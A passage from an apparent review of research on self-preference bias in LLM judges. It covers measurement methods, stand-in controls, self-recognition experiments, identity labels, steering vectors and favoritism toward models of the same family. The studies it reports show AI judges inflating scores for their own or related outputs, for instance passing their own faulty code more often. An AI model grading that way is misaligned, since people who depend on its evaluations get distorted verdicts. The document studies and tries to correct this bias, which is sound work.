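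The outside judges are also imperfect. In a check on 100 pairs, they agreed with human annotators 74% of the time and gave the stronger model a win rate of 66%, while the humans gave it 63%. A bias of 2 or 3 points is therefore within the outside judges' own error.

Scores from different pairings also aren't directly comparable, because the same bias has less effect when the answers differ more in quality. Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues model the probability that a judge picks its own answer as σ(quality gap + bias), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the answers are equally good, a bias of 0.5 raises the probability from 50% to 62%. If the judge's answer is better by 3 units, the same bias raises it only from 95.3% to 97.1%.

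### Pairs of equal quality

Comparing only answers of similar quality avoids this problem. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had 20 models answer 100 questions from AlpacaEval. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were not among the 20, scored every answer from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.25. Two answers counted as equally good if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. Each of the 20 models then judged its own answers against equally good ones by others, in both orders:

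bias = (share of pairs in which it picks its own answer both times) − (the same share for a designated answer when both texts are by other models)

LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, had the highest bias of the 20 models, at +0.307. It picked its own answer both times in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest bias, at −0.229. It picked its own answer in 19.3% of pairs, against a baseline of 42.2%. Eight models favored themselves, nine favored others, and three were close to neutral. A model's average quality had no clear relation to its bias.

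Yang and colleagues also tested whether each model could recognize the better answer when the scores differed by at least 2.5 points. Seven models were less than 80% accurate. DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking performed close to chance, which is implausibly poor for such capable models. The prompt for measuring bias required a single-letter answer, and if this test did too, the format may not have suited models that normally reason before answering. Of the 13 models that passed, six favored their own answers, four favored other models' answers and three were roughly neutral.

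The automatic matching was fairly accurate. Three human experts sorted 1,000 answers into groups of equal quality, and their groups agreed with the matching for 79.8% of pairs, in a sample chosen to be difficult.

The baseline corrects for judges that change their verdict when the order changes, but not for general preferences, such as one for long answers, which it was meant to remove. It covers every pair of outside texts twice, once with each text as the designated one, so a consistent choice counts as one hit and one miss whatever the judge prefers. The baseline therefore equals half the share of pairs on which the judge gave the same verdict in both orders. A judge that prefers long answers and also writes them will still appear to favor itself.

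### Criteria that a program can check

A judge has less room for taste if it only has to decide whether an answer meets a specific requirement. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested 12 judges with requirements that a program can verify. One benchmark, IFEval, has 541 prompts with instructions such as avoiding commas. From another, LiveCodeBench, they took 177 programming problems with 5,685 hidden tests, and the judge had to say whether the code would pass each test. They measured how often a judge was too generous:

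overestimation rate = (failed requirements the judge marks as met) / (all failed requirements)

self-preference ratio = (rate for the judge's own answers) / (average rate for unrelated models' answers)

A judge that is equally lenient with everyone has a ratio of 1. On IFEval, 11 of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, but the result was statistically significant for only two. On LiveCodeBench, most judges had ratios significantly above 1. The ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 6.0 for OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-oss-120B and 20.2 for GPT-5. The judges also tended to be too generous to other models in their own family.

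GPT-5 made few mistakes despite its high ratio, and 97% of its verdicts were right. Its overestimation rate for its own code can't exceed 100%, so with a ratio of 20, its rate for unrelated models was at most 5%. The ratio is high because GPT-5 almost never passed other models' faulty code and passed its own much more often.

One possible explanation is that a strong model's mistakes are harder to spot. Pombal and colleagues therefore grouped the programs by how accurately the 12 judges assessed them on average. In the three groups where GPT-5 had a measurable bias, its ratio was still between 7.4 and 14.7. But this check does not account for which problems GPT-5 itself finds difficult. GPT-5's code fails on problems it couldn't solve, while weaker models also fail on many that it finds easy. If GPT-5 misunderstood a problem when writing code, it will probably misunderstand it again when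 checking code. It could then miss the error in any model's code for that problem, without favoring its own.

Results on subjective criteria were mixed. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with human-written criteria, Pombal and colleagues used the majority vote of five large judges as the reference. GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 points out of 100 more than its general leniency would explain, while two Llama 4 judges scored themselves less generously than they scored others. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found a more uniform effect in another medical test, where eight judges ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher on average.

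### Swapping in another model's wrong answer

To find out whether authorship matters, an experimenter has to keep the problem the same and change only the author. Roytburg and colleagues did this with a stand-in, a model whose answer to the same problem was also wrong. The judge first compares its own wrong answer with a right one by a third model, called the reference. It then compares the stand-in's wrong answer with the same right one. In both cases the correct verdict is the reference answer, and the judge faces the same difficult problem. The test measures the difference:

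surplus = (probability of voting for its own wrong answer) − (probability of voting for the stand-in's wrong answer)

The experimenters run each comparison in both orders and, if there are several stand-ins, average over them. A judge that just guesses on difficult problems has a surplus of zero. Open-ended tasks have no strictly wrong answers, so there the same method uses answers that outside judges consider worse than the reference.

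Two judges on MATH500 illustrate the difference this makes:

| Judge | Votes for its own wrong answer | Votes for the stand-in's wrong answer | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 54.1% | 34.1% | +20.0 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 30.6% | 35.7% | −5.1 points |

Without the stand-in, both models seem to have a harmful bias, since both often voted for their own wrong answers. But Qwen2.5 72B also voted for other models' wrong answers about a third of the time, so only 20.0 of its 54.1 points could reflect favoritism. Llama 3.2 3B voted for other models' wrong answers slightly more often than for its own, so it judged these problems poorly but didn't favor itself.

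Roytburg and colleagues applied the test to 16 models, using a total of 37,448 pairs from nine datasets. They repeated four earlier experiments, including those of both Chen teams and of Panickssery, Bowman and Feng. On average, 89.6% of the measured self-preference also appeared with the stand-ins, leaving 10.4% that could be due to authorship. In 44% of the experiments the bias vanished or became negative, and half of the results lost statistical significance.

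Qwen2.5 0.5B, which had seemed to overrate itself by 41.7 points, voted almost at random. It gave its own inferior answers 49.8% of the votes and the stand-ins' inferior answers 50.0%. Judges were also about as uncertain when judging a stand-in's answer as when judging their own, and the entropy of their votes in the two conditions had a correlation of 0.85 across experiments.

The remaining tenth comes from averaging the percentage reductions in each experiment, which vary widely. Qwen2.5 72B kept 37% of its original bias on MATH500, and Gemma 2 9B kept 53% on AlpacaEval. The average also includes judges that prefer the stand-in, whose reductions of more than 100% offset some of the bias of other judges. If these negative surpluses count as zero, about 15% of the original bias remains.

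### How far to trust the stand-ins

The comparison is fair only if the two wrong answers are equally bad, and the matching doesn't guarantee this. Another model's answer can stand in for the judge's if it loses to the same reference, but one losing answer can be much better than another. On news summaries, GPT-4 preferred the stand-ins to its own by 17.8 points on one dataset and 22.8 on another. The stand-ins came from Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hermes 3 405B, which were all released after GPT-4 and may have written better summaries. The negative surplus is therefore weak evidence against the self-preference that Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found in summaries.

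A stand-in can also contain a different mistake from the judge's own answer. Suppose the correct answer to a problem is 15, but the judge answers 12 and the stand-in answers 20. When judging, the judge may repeat its error and agree with any text that arrives at 12. It would then favor its own answer without any preference for its own writing.

Roytburg and colleagues tested this on the three tasks with answer keys by using only stand-ins that gave the same wrong final answer as the judge. In a separate version, they used only the two models closest to the judge in overall accuracy. They considered the results consistent with the main test, but individual judges' surpluses varied quite a lot. Averaged over the three tasks, Qwen2.5 72B's surplus fell from 12.8 points in the main test to 7.9 in both stricter versions. Llama 3.3 70B's was 4.4 points in the main test, 13.5 with the same wrong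 answer and 2.1 with the models closest in accuracy. The surplus changed sign between versions for four of the 11 judges. Only Qwen2.5 72B had a surplus more than twice its standard error in every version.

A further weakness is that models, not people, decided which answer was better on open-ended tasks. Any two of the three labeling models agreed only moderately well (a kappa of 0.60 to 0.68, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Some results also rest on few cases. For example, Qwen2.5 72B made so few errors on MATH500 that its surplus of 20.0 points comes from 20 problems. Most of the judges date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about current models.

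### Where a bias remains

Despite these limits, just over half of the combinations of judge and dataset kept a significant surplus:

| Task | Judges tested | Judges with a significant surplus | Largest surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 11 | 2 | 20.0 points (Qwen2.5 72B) |
| Factual knowledge (MMLU) | 11 | 7 | 23.3 points (Llama 3.3 70B) |
| Programming (MBPP+) | 11 | 7 | 10.3 points (Qwen2.5 72B) |
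| General requests (AlpacaEval) | 8 | 5 | 22.9 points (Gemma 2 9B) |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 3 | 3 | 12.3 points (Gemma 2 9B) |
| German–English translation | 3 | 3 | 8.1 points (Gemma 2 9B) |
| Reading comprehension (QuALITY) | 3 | 1 | 6.5 points (Llama 4 Scout) |
| News summaries (two datasets) | 2 | 0 | None above zero |

The bias is most consistent in larger Qwen2.5 models. On MMLU, the surplus rose steadily with size, from 2.8 points for the 3B model to 19.3 for the 72B model. Llama 3.3 70B also had a large surplus on MMLU and a smaller one on programming, but none in mathematics. These results partly support the earlier finding that stronger models favor their errors more, although the surpluses are much smaller than the raw harmful rates. The small Llama and Gemma models had little or no surplus on tasks with answer keys, but Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B had a surplus on general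 requests, truthfulness and translation.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested newer judges in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, repeatedly chose 20 story ingredients from a list of 200 ready-made sentences. They then scored one another's selections on a seven-point scale without knowing which model had made them. Although the models wrote none of the sentences, a simple classifier could identify the model behind a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

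Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher scores on average, and Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points. But nearly all the other judges also rated Kimi's selections highly. Chae and colleagues therefore fitted a statistical model that separates four influences on a score: how strict the judge is, how good the selecting model's choices generally are, the particular selection, and whether it is the judge's own. With the other three influences accounted for, the ten judges scored their own selections 0.181 points higher. This difference fell to 0.003 when the researchers left out two judges whose scores varied too little to be informative. On every criterion, at least 81% of those two judges' ratings fell on two adjacent scores.

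This supports the view that most raw self-preference comes from differences in quality and from poor judging. It does not rule out that models prefer their own wording, because none of that wording was present. The average may also hide opposite biases. When the researchers let the effect differ between judges, it varied widely.

### Does reasoning before the verdict help?

Wei-Lin Chen's team proposed a simple remedy in which the judge reasons step by step (chain-of-thought) before giving its verdict. This lowered the harmful rate for all five judges they tested on all three tasks. Qwen2.5 7B improved the most in mathematics, from 56.9% to 19.3%, after writing only about 100 tokens of reasoning. Llama 3.3 70B improved much less on MMLU, from 73.4% to 68.5%.

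Models trained to reason at length usually did better still. On programming, Qwen2.5 32B had a harmful rate of 50.2% without reasoning and 30.1% with it, while a reasoning model built on the same base had a rate of 5.4%. But the reasoning model wrote its own answers, so it was judging a different set of errors.

A lower harmful rate could simply mean that reasoning helps a judge spot wrong answers by anyone. Roytburg and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with stand-ins. The table gives each judge's surplus in points, first without reasoning and then with it:

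| Judge | Mathematics | Factual knowledge | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −4.7 → −7.3 | 0.3 → −12.2 | 1.0 → 0.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −3.8 → 4.4 | 23.3 → 9.7 | 9.0 → 4.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.4 → 18.9 | 10.3 → −4.8 | 6.6 → 0.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | −2.8 → 18.4 | 12.9 → 10.3 | 6.9 → 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 12.4 → 8.3 | 17.1 → 10.3 | 0.5 → 2.3 |

The original improvement did not replicate consistently. With reasoning, judges voted for their own wrong answers more often in eight of the 15 cases, whereas Wei-Lin Chen's team had found a decrease in every case. The results were somewhat better for the surplus over the stand-ins, which fell in 11 cases. But it rose sharply in mathematics for two Qwen models and remained significant in seven cases. The runs with reasoning also covered many more problems, so the comparison is only approximate.

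Other studies give little reason to rely on this remedy. Yang and colleagues tried it on four judges with strong self-preference and found that it sometimes increased the bias slightly. Pombal and colleagues found that more reasoning effort did not reduce self-preference on IFEval. In Zhi-Yuan Chen's experiments, a reasoning model built on Qwen2.5 32B overrated itself by 4.8 points, while the ordinary chat version overrated itself by 2.6. However, another reasoning model built on the same base overrated itself by only 0.6.

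Two other remedies look more promising. Yang and colleagues had the judge choose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and went with the majority. This reduced the bias of all four judges, by 31.5% on average. Pombal and colleagues took a majority vote among five judges from different families. The vote reduced self-preference without eliminating it, and was at least as accurate as the individual judges. Neither team used stand-ins, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from less favoritism and how much from better judging.

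## Does recognition cause the preference?

Recognition can contribute to self-preference, but a judge does not seem to need it to favor its own text. The idea that recognition is the cause comes from Panickssery and colleagues, who trained models to recognize their own summaries and found that the models also came to prefer them. This explanation requires a judge to infer from a text that it is the author and to rate the text higher as a result. Later experiments provide fairly good evidence that telling a judge it wrote a text can raise the score. There is much less evidence that judges infer authorship themselves and that this changes their scores.

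### The summarization experiments

Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small chat version of Llama 2 summarize the same news articles, 1,000 from XSUM and 1,000 from CNN/DailyMail. XSUM includes a one-sentence human summary of each article, and CNN/DailyMail includes a few lines of highlights. The researchers then showed each model its own summary beside one by another model or a human. In separate prompts, they asked the model which summary was better and which one it had written.

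The models answered "1" or "2". The researchers rescaled the probabilities of these two answers to add up to 1, then averaged the probability for the model's own summary over both orders. This gave each model a recognition score and a preference score, with 0.5 as the neutral value. The averaging was necessary because, when the order changed, GPT-4 reversed its preference in 25% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 58% and Llama 2 in 89%.

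GPT-4 was 73.5% accurate at telling its own summaries from those written by GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and humans. For all three models, human summaries were the easiest to tell from their own. Llama 2 could not distinguish its summaries from those of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and GPT-3.5 had trouble distinguishing its own from GPT-4's. When the models saw only one summary at a time, only GPT-4 did noticeably better than chance, and it rarely identified any summary as its own, even when it had written it.

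The models also preferred their own summaries. If two models agreed on every comparison between their summaries, their preference scores would add up to 1. The sums were higher, so on some articles each model preferred its own summary. In those cases, either the summaries were equally good or at least one model was wrong.

### Training a model to recognize itself

To test for a causal link, Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to pick out their own summaries, using 500 articles for training and the other 500 for testing. Both models reached over 90% accuracy. Their preference for their own summaries also rose, although the training included no questions about quality. Across the training runs, the preference score rose roughly linearly with the recognition score. Training on one collection of articles also affected both scores on the other.

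The researchers found that fine-tuning had not made the models better writers. Judges gave the new summaries an average score of 0.46 against those by the original models, slightly below neutral. To see whether fine-tuning in general had side effects, the researchers also trained models on unrelated tasks: picking the longer summary, the one with more vowels or the more readable one, answering "1" every time, or answering at random. The self-recognition and self-preference scores of these models fell on the same line as those of the models trained for recognition.

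Preference still matched recognition in models trained for something else, which Panickssery and colleagues took as support for their hypothesis. But this also suggests that a common factor affects both scores, whatever the training task. That factor could be confidence, since fine-tuning made GPT-3.5 more confident in its answers and both scores are averages of confidence.

Suppose a model picks its own summary in 70% of pairs and the other summary in 30%, assigning a probability of 0.6 to its choice each time. Its preference score is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54. If training raises that probability to 0.95 without changing any choices, the score becomes 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.68. The recognition score can rise in the same way, so the two scores could rise together without either causing the other.

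Confidence cannot explain everything, because the models' choices also became more accurate. But the two questions were very similar. Both included an article and the same two summaries and required the answer "1" or "2". A model that has just learned to choose its own summary in this format might keep choosing it when asked about quality instead.

The results for individual pairs are also mixed. Panickssery and colleagues measured the rank correlation between a model's confidence that it wrote a summary and its preference for that summary, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. For GPT-3.5 on XSUM, the correlation rose from 0.41 to 0.69 after two training examples and to 0.74 after 500. For Llama 2, it fell from 0.73 to 0.58 after 500 examples, even though recognition improved greatly. The researchers therefore limited their claim to a model's general ability to recognize its own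 summaries, and did not claim to have shown that a model prefers a particular summary because it recognizes it.

Preference might also influence which text a model says it wrote. Davidson and colleagues found that models asked to pick their own answer tended to pick the best one. This would explain why Llama 2 failed to distinguish its summaries from those of stronger models, and why GPT-4, the strongest of the three, seemed to recognize itself best. This explanation fits the fine-tuned models less well, because they were trained directly on the correct answers.

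Panickssery and colleagues described their results as initial evidence and wrote that proof would require tools for examining a model's internal mechanisms. In a simpler test that involved no training, they labeled each summary with its source, either correctly or with the labels swapped, and asked the models which was better. On XSUM, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 reversed their preferences when the labels were swapped, favoring the summary wrongly labeled as their own. The swap made no clear difference on CNN/DailyMail, or for Llama 2 on either collection. Labels can therefore change a model's preference, but not reliably, and the models didn't need to recognize their own summaries in this test because the sources were labeled.

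### Was there a bias to explain?

These experiments had no independent measure of which summary was better, so they did not show that the preference was undeserved. In 2026 Roytburg and colleagues repeated them with GPT-5 as the reference judge. They also added stand-ins, which were other models' summaries that GPT-5 also rated worse than the alternative. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 showed no more preference for their own summaries than for the stand-ins.

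When GPT-5 rated a summary the worse of the two, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 voted for it 67–70% of the time if it was a stand-in and 47–50% of the time if it was their own. Their votes for their own worse summaries therefore may not show a harmful bias toward themselves. GPT-3.5 preferred the stand-ins by 22.2 points on CNN/DailyMail and 19.8 on XSUM, about as much as GPT-4 did. As with GPT-4, the stand-ins came from newer models that may have written better summaries, and each result rests on only 59 to 173 cases.

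The reanalysis weakens the causal argument, because the original models had no clear self-preference that needed explaining. But it did not include the fine-tuned models, so training models to recognize their own output may still increase the preference.

Later evidence from other tasks fits the recognition hypothesis better. Pombal and colleagues asked nine judges whether they had written each output, and compared how lenient they were toward outputs they said were theirs and toward the rest. The table gives the self-preference ratio for each group. A ratio of 1 means the judges were equally lenient toward their own outputs and those of unrelated models.

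| Task | Own outputs the judge recognized | Own outputs it did not recognize |
|---|---|---|
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 1.88 | 0.72 |
| Medical conversations (HealthBench) | 1.01 | 0.78 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 1.16 | 1.09 |

In programming, the judges were too lenient only toward code they recognized, and they were stricter with the rest of their own code than with other models' code. On IFEval, the difference was within the margin of error. However, the judges' claims of authorship were not random. A judge that mistakes faulty code for good code may be more likely both to pass it and to claim it. The figures also combine nine judges, so the gap could partly reflect differences between judges that claim a lot of code and those that claim little.

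### Hiding and revealing the names

An obvious precaution is to hide the names of the models, but this does not remove self-preference. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* tested eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, on 620 questions from practicing physicians. Every model answered every question and then ranked all eight answers without seeing the names. The instructions also told the judges not to guess which model had written what. For each answer, the researchers calculated

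bias = (average rank from the seven other judges) − (rank from the model that wrote it)

A positive value means the model placed its own answer closer to the top than the others did. All eight models had a positive bias, with an average of 1.22 places. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest, at 2.94 places. It ranked its own answers at about 1.7 on average, while the other judges ranked them at about 4.7. Qwen 3.8 27B had the smallest, at 0.32. It usually placed its own answers near the bottom, but not quite as low as the others did.

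The bias was about the same, at 1.26 places, when the judges ranked 100 of the questions without a list of criteria. It was smaller in 200 simulated consultations, at 0.53 to 0.62 places depending on how much of the conversation the judges saw.

The researchers then repeated the ranking for 200 questions, this time labelling each answer with the name of the model that wrote it. The average bias fell from 1.24 places to 1.15, about 8%. It fell for seven of the eight judges, but only Claude Opus 5's decrease was statistically significant on its own. Hiding the names therefore did not reduce the bias.

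The result shows that judges don't need a label to favor their own answers. The study did not test whether they could recognize their answers by style, so the preference may still depend on recognition. The study also lacks a completed physician review, so it measures bias against the opinion of the other seven judges. A model with unusual standards for medical answers would presumably write answers that meet those standards and rank them higher than the other judges do. It would then have a positive bias even if it could not tell which answer was its own.

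The study also found that, on average, judges ranked the two answers from their own family 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. The researchers warn that this average includes each judge's ranking of its own answer, so it cannot show whether judges independently favor the other model in their family.

The average of 1.27 places still suggests that judges also substantially favor the other model in their family. Each family has two judges and two answers, so judges rank their own answers in two of the four combinations. If the average weights all four equally and judges favored only themselves, it should be about 0.6 places, half of the bias toward their own answers. The preference for the other model could come from shared standards, without either model recognizing the other.

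### Telling the judge that a text is its own

It is easier to test whether belief in authorship affects a score, because an experimenter can supply the belief. Chae and colleagues did this with the selections of story ingredients, for which judges had shown no clear self-preference when they saw no labels. For each of the ten judges, they made 40 pairs, each matching one of the judge's own selections with another model's selection that the judge had scored nearly the same. The judge then scored every selection six more times, three times labeled "your own selection" and three times labeled "another language model", so half of the labels were false.

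Judges scored selections 0.43 points higher on the seven-point scale when they were labeled "your own selection" than when they carried the other label. The true author changed scores by only 0.02 points. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label than under the other. Compared with their unlabeled scores, six judges raised their scores under the "own" label and lowered them under the other. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores under the "own" label, and GPT-5.5 only lowered them under the other. Llama 4 Maverick lowered its scores under both labels, but less under the "own" label.

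The effect was smaller and less uniform on longer texts. Chae and colleagues had the ten models write 90 research proposals, then had a different model even out the style of the proposals. On a ten-point scale, the "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 points and the novelty score by 0.24, but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12. The judges seem to associate their own work with certain qualities, so the label does more than make their scoring more lenient overall.

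These results appear to conflict with the medical study, in which revealing the names slightly reduced the bias. The difference may lie in the labels. "Your own selection" identifies the judge as the author, whereas a name does so only if the judge knows which model it is. A name also carries a reputation. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) used filenames that indicated only the type of author, and found that judges slightly preferred texts labeled as human over those labeled as a language model's. The effect of a label often depended more on the particular text than on any general preference.

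### Giving a model another identity

Some models can't correctly give their own name unless the prompt supplies it. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, used this to separate a model's true identity from the one it has been given. They ran 72 experiments with about 41,000 queries on eight models. In the main task, a model saw a list of positive words such as "love" and "peace" and negative words such as "hate" and "war", and wrote one of two model names after each. A model that assigns all the positive words to itself and all the negative ones to the other model scores 100%, and one with no preference scores about 50%.

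On the public websites, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 all strongly favored themselves, with averages of 87–98%. When the researchers used OpenAI's programming interface instead, GPT-4o's preference disappeared. The website adds hidden instructions, which apparently begin by telling the model that it is ChatGPT, and the programming interface does not. One added line was enough to restore the preference or reverse it:

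| Identity given to GPT-4o | Favors GPT over Gemini | Favors GPT over Claude |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7% | 51.3% |
| ChatGPT | 94.3% | 91.2% |
| The competing model | 0.2% | 0.4% |

A false identity had a less complete effect on Gemini 2.0 Flash. It favored itself over GPT 98.9% of the time when given its true identity and 55.6% of the time when given GPT's, which was not clearly different from chance. Four open-weight models also favored themselves when given their true identity, and a false identity weakened or reversed this preference. A model also favored "Kingo", an invented name with no reputation, after the researchers gave it that identity.

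The preference extended to companies. GPT-4o favored OpenAI over Google 97.9% of the time under the ChatGPT identity and 10.0% of the time under the Gemini identity. The effect on chief executives was weaker, because the models already preferred some of them to others. GPT-4o favored Google's Sundar Pichai over OpenAI's Sam Altman under both identities, though less strongly as ChatGPT.

Lehr and colleagues also tested practical decisions, such as rating a job candidate who praised one model and dismissed another, or judging the safety of a medical chatbot built on one of them. The models rated the option linked to their assigned identity significantly higher in 20 of 24 tests. Most differences were small, often less than a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. One of the largest was in the chatbot safety ratings. When assigned the ChatGPT identity, GPT-4o rated the GPT version 0.15 points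 safer than the Gemini version, but when assigned the Gemini identity, it rated the Gemini version 0.55 points safer.

Two checks tested whether the added line merely put a name into the model's context or invited it to play a role. The line "You are not ChatGPT" did not produce a preference for GPT and often strengthened the preference for the other model, so the name alone was not responsible. An instruction to be neutral and unbiased barely changed the results, which is weaker evidence against role-playing because a model could follow the instruction poorly while still playing a role. In another test without any assigned identity, the models linked positive words to "me" and "myself", which suggests that the preference exists before the model is given a name.

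The experiments show that a model's preference can follow the identity it is given, even when that identity is false. But they concern names and products, not the model's own writing. They don't show that a judge can recognize its own text in a blind comparison, or that recognizing it would lead the judge to give it a higher score.

### Steering the preference

If researchers can find self-preference in a model's activations, they might be able to remove it. In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tried this with Llama 3.1 8B, using a method similar to the one Ackerman and Panickssery used to change a model's claims of authorship. Llama compared its own summaries of 1,000 XSUM articles with those of GPT-3.5. Three outside models decided by majority which summary was better, so the researchers could separate Llama's justified votes for its own summaries from its unjustified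 ones.

They then built steering vectors, which are fixed sets of numbers added to the activations in one of the model's layers. For one type, they subtracted the average activations for biased verdicts from the average for fair ones. For the other, they trained the vector to make the biased answer less likely and the fair one more likely. They built both types from prompts that hid the authorship and from prompts that revealed it. The table shows how many of Llama's original verdicts each method reversed. A perfect method would reverse all the unjustified verdicts and none of the others.

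| Method | Unjustified votes for own summary | Justified votes for own summary | Correct votes for GPT-3.5's summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged vector, authorship hidden | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Averaged vector, authorship revealed | 97% | 93% | 20% |
| Trained vector, authorship hidden | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| Trained vector, authorship revealed | 23% | 78% | 83% |
| Fine-tuning on preferred verdicts | 49% | 11% | 8% |

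Three of the four vectors reversed 97% of the unjustified votes, while a written reminder about self-preference reversed none. But the averaged vectors also reversed most of the justified votes. They mainly pushed Llama away from its own summary, whether or not that summary was better. The trained vector from the hidden condition reversed about half of the correct verdicts of both kinds, and the one from the revealed condition made the verdicts worse overall. Fine-tuning corrected fewer biased verdicts but left most of the correct ones unchanged.

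Barzdukas and colleagues concluded that a single direction in the activations captures only part of the preference. They also suspected that Llama's position bias had interfered, even though they had discarded pairs in which the verdict depended on the order. The vectors came from verdicts about quality, so they could represent recognition, a preference for a certain style, or the choice of one summary over the other. A more direct test of the causal claim would change only a judge's recognition of its own text and measure whether its judgment of the quality changes.

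### One route among several

A model's belief that it wrote something can be enough to raise the score it gives. Judges gave the same selection a higher score when they believed it was their own, even if another model had made it. This did not hold for the CNN/DailyMail summaries or the feasibility scores, and it depended on an experimenter supplying the belief. When a system asks a model to review and improve its own draft, the prompt can supply the same belief by saying who wrote the draft. Such systems are therefore probably more exposed to this effect than blind comparisons.

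Self-preference does not appear to require recognition. Llama 3 8B largely failed to tell its text from that of other chat models when the texts were the same length, but its close successor, Llama 3.1 8B, kept a significant self-preference on several tasks in the comparison with stand-ins. These results are only suggestive because they come from different versions and tasks. Experiments in which judges favor student models whose text they cannot recognize are more direct evidence.

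Recognition is therefore one possible cause of self-preference. Where it does cause a preference, that preference would probably extend to the developer's other models, because current models are much better at identifying which developer's model wrote a text than which exact model did.

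## Do judges favor other models from the same developer's family?

Judges often favor other models from their own developer, but the effect is usually a few percentage points, and some families don't show it. It is easy to mismeasure because a judge may rate its relatives highly for writing good answers, and a family average may include the judge's own answers, as the 1.27-place average in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* does. Pombal and colleagues separated judges' own answers from those of their relatives and found that judges were too lenient toward the relatives on requirements that a program can check. Most judging tasks have no such check, so much of the evidence comes from comparing judges with one another.

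### Four open families judging one another

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four model families with public weights: Meta's Llama 3.1, Alibaba's Qwen2.5, Google's Gemma 2 and 01.AI's Yi 1.5. Each family supplied a judge and a candidate. The candidates answered 194 prompts from three collections of chatbot requests. For each prompt, every judge compared the answers from all six pairs of candidates, seeing each pair in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments.

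The researchers averaged the verdicts from the two orders. A candidate scored 1 if it won in both orders and 0.5 if the verdict changed with the order. Its support from a judge is its average score over 582 comparisons. The four support values from one judge add up to 2 because the two scores in each comparison add up to 1. A judge that favors no candidate gives each 0.5.

| Candidate family | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other three judges | Own judge minus other judges | Own judge's support for this family minus its support for the other families |
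|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | +0.076 | +0.160 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | +0.034 | +0.056 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | +0.084 | +0.057 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | +0.076 | −0.004 |

The last column shows whether each judge supports its own family more than other families. This is the most obvious test for favoritism, but it mostly measures which family wrote the better answers. Across the four families, it has a correlation of 0.95 with the candidate's general strength. Qwen looks strongly biased by this measure and Yi looks neutral, but Qwen's answers were popular with every judge and Yi's were unpopular.

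Comparing different judges on the same candidate fixes this problem. Yi's judge gave Yi's answers 0.497 and the other families' answers an average of 0.501, so it seemed to have no preference. But the other three judges gave the same Yi answers 0.421, which is 7.6 points lower than Yi's judge did. The gap was the same size for Qwen's judge and Qwen's answers.

The support that judge j gives candidate c can be written as

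support(j, c) = 0.5 + b(c) + g(j, c)

where b is the candidate's general strength and g is the judge's particular leaning toward that candidate. Any support above 0.5 has to come from the other three candidates, a third from each on average, so comparing families under one judge gives 4/3 × (b + g). Comparing judges on one family gives 4/3 × g, without the strength term. For Yi, b is −0.060 and g is +0.057, which nearly cancel in the first comparison. For Qwen, b is +0.063 and g is again +0.057, so they add up.

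With the candidate held fixed, all four families had a positive lift, ranging from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma. The average lift was 6.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 8.4.

### Which sizes wrote and which judged

Each family in the study includes a large and a small model, such as Llama 3.1 70B and 8B. The large models were the main judges. Awuni and colleagues don't state which size wrote the answers, but they say no judge evaluated its own text, so the small models presumably wrote them. In that case, the 6.7 points measure how a large model judges answers from a smaller one in the same family.

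Two of the study's checks used the small models as judges. The average lift was 4.6 points in one check and 6.6 points in the other, which ran the judges at full numerical precision on about a third of the prompts. If the small models also wrote the answers, these judges were grading their own text, and the checks measured self-preference instead of family preference. The similar size of the lifts would then suggest that judges favor a relative's text about as much as their own, although small judges may simply be less consistent.

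The two sizes here probably don't share a base model, as in most families. Gemma 2's smaller models learned from a larger one, and Gemma had the largest lift, but one family isn't enough evidence that this training caused the lift.

### Quality, predictability and position

Awuni and colleagues also fitted statistical models to predict which candidate a judge would support. With no other factors included, candidates from the judge's family had 1.31 times the odds of support that other candidates had (a log-odds coefficient of 0.270). The coefficient rose slightly, to 0.301, after they controlled for measures of quality, length and style similarity, and for differences between families and types of prompt.

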